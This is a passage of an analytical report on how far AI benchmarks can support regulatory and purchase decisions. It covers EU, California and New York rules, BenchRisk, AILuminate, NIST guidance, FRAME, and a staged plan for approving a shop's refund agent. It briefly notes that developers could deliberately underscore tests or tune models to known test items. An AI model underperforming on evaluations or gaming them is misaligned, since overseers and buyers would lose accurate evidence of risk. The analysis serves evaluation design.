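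The unpublished forecast is easier to accept here because the decision was cautious. If Anthropic is wrong, it will have prepared too early. Such a forecast would be a much weaker reason to declare that the company had *not* met the threshold, since a mistake could then leave the public without protection.

The practical consequences are still uncertain. The policy's plans at this threshold include better security, more thorough testing of safeguards, and records of all critical AI development that AI can search for threats. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. Because Anthropic has tied its decision to future models, it isn't clear whether this requirement already applies to reports on current ones.

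### What the laws ask for

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators may use indicators and benchmarks to assess whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which would classify it as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of models classified as posing systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model do harm.

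The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it should draw out a model's abilities as fully as realistic attackers could. They can also compare a new model with a reference model already judged safe. If the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, and no other known difference would increase the risk, the developer can skip some requirements, such as getting independent outside evaluators. This is perhaps the clearest case of a benchmark score changing what a developer has to do. This use of a ranking is sensible if the developer tests both models equally hard.

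California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large developers set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could violate it by presenting a test it knew to be broken as evidence of safety.

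New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. None of these laws sets a benchmark score that a model must stay below. Under the California law, two companies could choose different thresholds for the same danger, test for it differently, and both comply. A reader of their reports may learn how each company reached its decision but not be able to tell which model is more dangerous.

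### Standard tests and fixed pass marks

Standard tests would make those reports easier to compare. If every developer ran the same biology test with the same tools and number of attempts, a regulator could see that one model scored 70% and another 40%, and outside evaluators could repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may currently run and score the same benchmark differently. Dangerous test items would have to stay confidential, but an independent evaluator could hold them. An outside check is especially valuable when the developer's evidence is secret, as in the Anthropic case.

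A fixed maximum score for releasing a model is harder to justify. Nobody knows exactly which score on a biology test corresponds to an unacceptable increase in the risk of an attack, and the right maximum can change after release if better tools let the same model do more. A maximum would also reverse the usual incentive to inflate scores, because a developer that needs a low score has a reason to use weak prompts or stop testing early.

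Semafor reports that Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One reason an executive gave for the change was that it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is an argument against one company binding itself, and it would have much less force against a fixed limit that applied to all of them.

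Giving up fixed limits also has a drawback. A company can then choose the pass mark after seeing the score, so it can always find a reason to release its model, particularly if a rival is about to release a similar one.

A fixed score works better as a trigger for further testing. Many developers already specify in advance how large an improvement will lead to a fuller assessment, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They can set the trigger low because a false alarm only leads to more testing, whereas a missed capability could lead to deaths. In the earlier example, where 10% of models have the dangerous ability, the good test would flag 27 of every 100 models for closer examination. Eighteen of those would be harmless, and the test would still miss one dangerous model.

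## How would a benchmark fit for deployment decisions be built?

Many of the faults that make benchmarks poor evidence are avoidable, such as public answers and vague claims about what the items cover. McGregor and colleagues read the documentation of 26 popular language-model benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark can fail, along with 196 remedies. They turned the list into BenchRisk, a rating system that estimates how well a benchmark's makers have guarded against misleading decision-makers.

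### Scoring the risk in a benchmark

BenchRisk sorts the failures into five dimensions: correctness (bias in the scores), consistency (random variation), comprehensiveness (coverage), intelligibility (whether users will understand the results), and longevity (whether the results will stay usable).

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, which experts estimated, and a likelihood that starts at 1 because the method assumes the worst until the makers do something about it. The risk is severity times likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. The experts gave this failure a severity of 0.8. The makers of AILuminate, the safety benchmark, don't offer official tests on demand, which by the experts' estimate cuts the likelihood from 1.0 to 0.3. The risk removed is

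$$0.8\times1.0-0.8\times0.3=0.56.$$

If a second remedy halved the remaining likelihood, the likelihood would fall to 0.15 and the risk removed would rise to 0.68. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no limit on runs and gets no credit here. BenchRisk adds up the risk removed in each dimension and rescales the total to run from 0 (no protection) to 100 (protection against every known failure).

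| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI, private set | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 |

All 24 benchmarks other than AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI set score below 30 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the makers' goals, since most of them were academics with good reasons to publish their data. The private ARC-AGI set scores higher because it is part of a competition, which has to hide its test. Even so, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on it over four years, and its makers now believe that systems have overfitted to it. Benchmark makers who hide the items therefore also need to limit the number of attempts.

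None of the 26 benchmarks scores above 59 for comprehensiveness, and 16 have no safeguard against defining their task too broadly to cover it. The makers can easily fix this by narrowing what they claim their benchmarks measure.

The scores are less reliable than they look. When five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. Their overall agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is usually called moderate. A second reviewer checked each published score, which should have caught some errors. The weights are also judgements. If limiting the number of runs cut the likelihood only to 0.6, the remedy in the example would remove 0.32 of risk instead of 0.56.

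Adding up the remedies can also hide a fatal flaw. If a dimension had ten equally severe failures and a benchmark's makers had addressed nine, it would score 90, even if the tenth was that the answer key was on the internet. BenchRisk also rates what the makers did, mostly from their own documents, without checking whether the answers are right. SWE-Bench Pro had human review and a hidden set of tasks, but about 30% of its public tasks were still broken.

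The benchmark at the top of the table, AILuminate, presents a conflict of interest. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, and Sean McGregor and three other BenchRisk authors co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025). The list of failures began with problems that people had noticed while building AILuminate and its predecessor, so it would be surprising if AILuminate did badly on it. McGregor and colleagues mark the shared authorship in their results and acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they started with. The predecessor also had a shared author but scored only 21 for longevity, so shared authorship doesn't guarantee a good result.

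AILuminate's lead in longevity is believable anyway, because anyone can check that most of the other benchmarks are public. Its lead in correctness and intelligibility needs confirmation from people who had no part in it. BetterBench, an earlier rating of benchmark quality, offers no evidence either way, because McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between its ratings and BenchRisk's. Benchmarks get credit on BetterBench for making their test data accessible and on BenchRisk for withholding it.

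### A benchmark made for buyers

AILuminate tests whether a chat system gives harmful replies in 12 hazard categories. According to MLCommons, version 1.0 of the safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. Developers can therefore prepare for the kind of question without seeing the official ones, and outsiders can inspect the practice half. A combination of tuned models judges the replies. The wider family of tests now includes English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons has run it on 109 models, according to its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

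Buyers get one of five grades instead of a percentage. Four of them compare the system with a reference system. If the reference system gave harmful replies to 2% of the prompts, the grades would work out like this:

| Grade | Rule | Share of harmful replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
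| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | A fixed goal | Below 0.1% |

A grade is easier to read than "97.4% safe", and AILuminate was the only benchmark of the 26 whose makers had studied with potential users how to present the results. But a grade gives a buyer less information. In this example, a system that gave 130 harmful replies to the 12,000 private prompts and one that gave 350 would both be graded Good. Every grade except Excellent is also relative to a reference system, so a buyer can't judge from it whether a system is safe enough without knowing how safe the reference system is. And because the prompts are deliberately hazardous, a 1% rate of harmful replies doesn't mean that 1% of ordinary conversations will go wrong.

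MLCommons states that the safety test covers only a single message and reply, and only harm from what the reply contains. The shop could learn nothing from it about wrong refunds, which happen over several messages and through a payment tool. A related test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, is still a draft in version 0.5. MLCommons warns that its grader's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. More benchmark makers should print such warnings next to their scores.

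For agents, MLCommons started from almost exactly the shop's problem. MLCommons (2025) asked its members to imagine that they had to decide on launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to say what evaluations they would need. The result so far is a prototype by McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*. It has these levels:

- R0, research grade: research benchmarks suggest that an agent may be able to do the task.
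- R1, capable: it does the task correctly in usual circumstances.
- R2, bounded: it stays within the task.
- R3, confidential, controlled and robust: it protects private data, asks for consent before serious actions, and copes with unusual cases. Testers can check these three in parallel.
- R4, secure: it resists attackers.
- R5, reliable: among other things, it is predictable and can explain its actions.

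The ladder is mainly a way to save money. Thousands of tasks would need their own benchmarks, and good ones are expensive, so MLCommons would build the next level for a task only once some agent has reached the level below. For example, if no agent can process a return, nobody has to pay for a test of whether agents resist fraudsters while processing returns. Buyers would then use the benchmark to find a few candidates and run their own acceptance tests on those.

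This division of labour seems right, but the order of the levels is awkward for the shop. Predictability comes last, yet the shop needs to know whether the agent treats the same request the same way before letting it issue any refund alone. An agent that forgets the restocking fee three times in ten could still pass R1 to R4. The prototype also provides much less than the plan. Its first benchmarks, which include airline booking and retail order management, are evidence for R0 only.

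### Better tests, or better observation?

NIST's guidance is meant to make automated tests more trustworthy, while FRAME, a research programme at Virginia State University, collects evidence from people using the systems.

NIST organised its draft guidance, AI 800-2, around choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its own guidance on the draft. An evaluator should write down the purpose of the test before choosing a benchmark, read some of the items, and compare the automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can score. For example, a refund agent's final database entry is easier to check automatically than its explanation to the customer.

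The guidance's principles of comparability and realism conflict, because systems are easier to compare when they share the same prompts and settings, but a realistic test runs each one as its owner will use it. The network resolves this by grading every system the same way and letting the purpose of the test decide the rest. For the shop, each vendor runs its agent with its own prompts, since that is the product on sale, and one grader applies the shop's policy to all of them. Whoever runs the test should record these choices, because small changes in method can have a large effect on the results, as UK AISI reports from joint government exercises.

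The network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, where the shop most needs help, although the network says many of its practices apply to them. Princeton University criticised the NIST draft for treating repeated runs as an optional setting. It asked for reliability to be a separate goal of evaluation, and for reports to include the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. These additions are sensible, and a buyer can ask a vendor for them without waiting for a final standard.

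NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. The organisation still has to supply the test cases and the judgement.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes FRAME, which tests AI systems with the kinds of users that a script leaves out. People vary in how they phrase requests, interpret answers and work around failures. Schwartz and Waters call this variety "user entropy" and argue that it often decides whether a deployment succeeds, but that benchmarks treat it as noise. In FRAME, large panels of remote participants work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, in whatever way they like, and report what happened. The software logs how many steps they took, whether they overrode the AI and when they gave up. Scripted chatbot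 sessions run through the same scenarios, and human and AI graders apply the same categories to both kinds of session.

Comparing the panels with the scripts is the best part of the design. Suppose scripted customers get the right refund in 94% of sessions and real people in 75%. The 19-point gap measures the effect of what the script left out, and evaluators could check the logs to see whether people gave up, misread a reply or forgot to mention that the box was open. Tests with simulated patients missed this kind of failure in the UK medical study.

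FRAME would turn the logs into six groups of measures, including how much people use a system, extra work, signs of harm, and effects on culture. A shop would mostly want the measures of rework and value. Schwartz and Waters leave the exact formulas for later and report no trial results, so there is no evidence yet that the measures predict anything better than a benchmark does.

"Real-world" is also a generous label, because participants do made-up tasks in a controlled environment, partly to protect them and to keep companies' data private. Someone pretending to return a lamp doesn't stand to lose €80 and has no reason to lie about the condition of the box. So although FRAME represents the shop's customers better than τ-bench does, a pilot with those customers would be better still.

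### From a shortlist to a limited release

None of these approaches is enough on its own to justify approving the refund agent, but each can help with part of the decision. The shop could decide in four stages, each using evidence that is more expensive and closer to the real job than the last. Before the first stage, it would limit the agent to refunds under €50 on unopened goods, which make up 500 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests. A correct refund saves €1 and a mistake costs €12 on average, so the agent must get 92.3% of these requests right to break even.

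| Stage | Decision | Evidence | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores | Which vendors to test | Results on benchmarks that resemble returns work | Drop vendors clearly behind the leaders, and postpone the project if the leaders do badly too |
| The shop's own cases | Which agent to try with customers | 400 past requests, run in a copy of the shop's software | Drop an agent with fewer than 379 correct, or with any refund to the wrong person |
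| Supervised pilot | Whether the agent may pay without approval | 2,000 proposed refunds that staff approve or correct | Stop after more than 50 corrections in the first 500, or any proposed payment to the wrong person |
| Limited release | Whether to continue, widen or withdraw | A weekly check of 100 random refunds, plus complaints | Go back to staff approval after 10 errors in a weekly check, a payment to the wrong person, or a change of model |

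The shop should fill in the last column before it sees any results. It then has to check whether the evidence at each stage can determine which action to take, which is the condition Mansouri and Arai set for a benchmark.

A rough ranking from public scores is enough to narrow thirty vendors to four, as long as the scores are for the agents on sale. The 92.3% shouldn't be the pass mark for these scores, because it applies to the shop's own requests. If two vendors score too close together to separate, the shop can keep both, since one more candidate adds little work to the next stage.

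The shop's staff draw 400 of last year's requests at random, and two employees independently decide the right outcome for each. An agent passes if it gets at least 379 right (94.75%), because the 95% confidence interval then starts at about 92.6% or higher, just above break-even. An agent with a true accuracy of 96% would pass about nine times in ten, and one at break-even would pass about 4% of the time.

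That 4% applies to one agent and one attempt. If all four candidates were only at break-even and made unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one passed would be about 14%. The risk also rises if the shop keeps adding cases and checking the interval until an agent passes. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of passing a break-even agent roughly triples. So the shop has to fix the number of cases in advance and test the winner on new requests in the pilot.

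The records of old requests also contain only what customers wrote to human staff, so if a new agent asks a question that the staff never asked, somebody has to invent the customer's answer. The shop could borrow from FRAME and have a few dozen people play customers, giving them a situation ("the lamp was the wrong colour and you have deleted the confirmation email") but no script.

In the supervised pilot, the agent talks to real customers for four weeks, but an employee approves every refund. An agent at the break-even error rate would make about 38 mistakes in its first 500 proposals, so more than 50 corrections is strong evidence that the agent's error rate is higher than break-even.

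A low number of corrections is harder to interpret, because employees who have seen 200 good proposals may stop reading them. The shop can measure this by planting mistakes. Suppose it slips 50 wrong proposals into the queue, with payment blocked, and staff catch 40 of them. If they also correct 60 of the agent's 2,000 real proposals, the agent probably made about 60/0.8 = 75 mistakes, for an error rate of 3.8%. The catch rate could plausibly be as low as 69%, which would mean about 87 mistakes, or 4.4%. Both are well below the 7.7% that the shop can afford. (This assumes that the planted mistakes are about as easy to spot as the agent's own.)

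If the pilot sends no payments to the wrong person, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that such payments happen in fewer than about 0.15% of cases, or roughly three every four weeks at this volume. Further testing would protect the shop less than setting the payment tool to block any refund that doesn't go back to the card that paid for the order.

In the limited release, the agent pays refunds by itself, within the same limits. Complaints are poor evidence of its accuracy because a customer who gets €8 too much rarely complains, so staff also check 100 random refunds a week. If the agent's error rate is 4%, a weekly sample will contain ten or more errors by chance less than once in two years. If an update pushes the error rate to 12%, the shop has a 77% chance of seeing that many in the first week. Until the shop notices the problem, it loses about €280 a week.

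If the vendor changes the model, the shop retests the agent on the 400 cases and requires staff approval until it passes. If the shop wants to add opened goods, it needs a new sample of cases involving them, because the evidence so far covers only unopened goods.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

A small firm may not be able to afford this. Suppose it costs €3,000 to connect four agents to a copy of the shop's software, and €800 to have two employees each decide the same 400 cases at €1 per case. At 96% accuracy, the agent gains the shop about €240 a week on 500 refunds, and the weekly check costs €100, so the shop recovers the €3,800 in 27 weeks. A shop with a tenth of the requests would gain €24 a week and need three years to recover that amount, even without weekly checks.

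The objection is right for small shops, but that doesn't mean they should rely on the public score. They can have the agent draft refunds for a person to approve, which requires much less evidence. They can also share the cost. Schwartz and Waters want FRAME to run its panels centrally, so that each organisation doesn't have to, and to publish some headline results. But the detailed results are for paying sponsors, who also choose many of the questions. FRAME says sponsors have no control over methods or publication, but their choice of questions could still leave small shops unstudied. A trade association could represent small shops better. Large public buyers already have some help. NIST reports an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation when US federal agencies buy AI.

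Secrecy is a more serious problem, because buyers have to trust whoever keeps the test hidden. The organisations in MLCommons' working group include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have the expertise but also sell the kind of models AILuminate tests. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark makers declare which remedies they have applied, without providing evidence. Since outsiders can't see everything, these declarations would make the ratings better informed, but a rating based on unchecked statements from the benchmark's makers is weak support for a purchase.

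Publishing half the prompts, as MLCommons does, helps outsiders find faulty items but not faults in the grader. An outside auditor could check both under a confidentiality agreement, or a public body could hold the test, with the advantage that it isn't selling a model. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

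Any new measure that affects sales will also become a target. A vendor can tune a chat system on AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts, and a benchmark maker can earn BenchRisk points by adopting the easiest remedies first. Schwartz and Waters say FRAME's measures are for learning and not for optimisation, but whether they are used that way will depend on buyers. If shops start to require a low rework rate, vendors will try to lower it, perhaps by making it harder for customers to reopen a case.

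The shop's own cases are the least harmful ones for a vendor to optimize for, because an agent that gets better at them mostly gets better at the job. The shop still shouldn't hand them over. It can tell each vendor the total score and describe the kinds of mistakes the agent made, and it can reserve another 200 cases that no vendor's agent has ever run. If an updated agent gets 98% on the old cases and 91% on the reserved ones, it has probably learned the old cases specifically.
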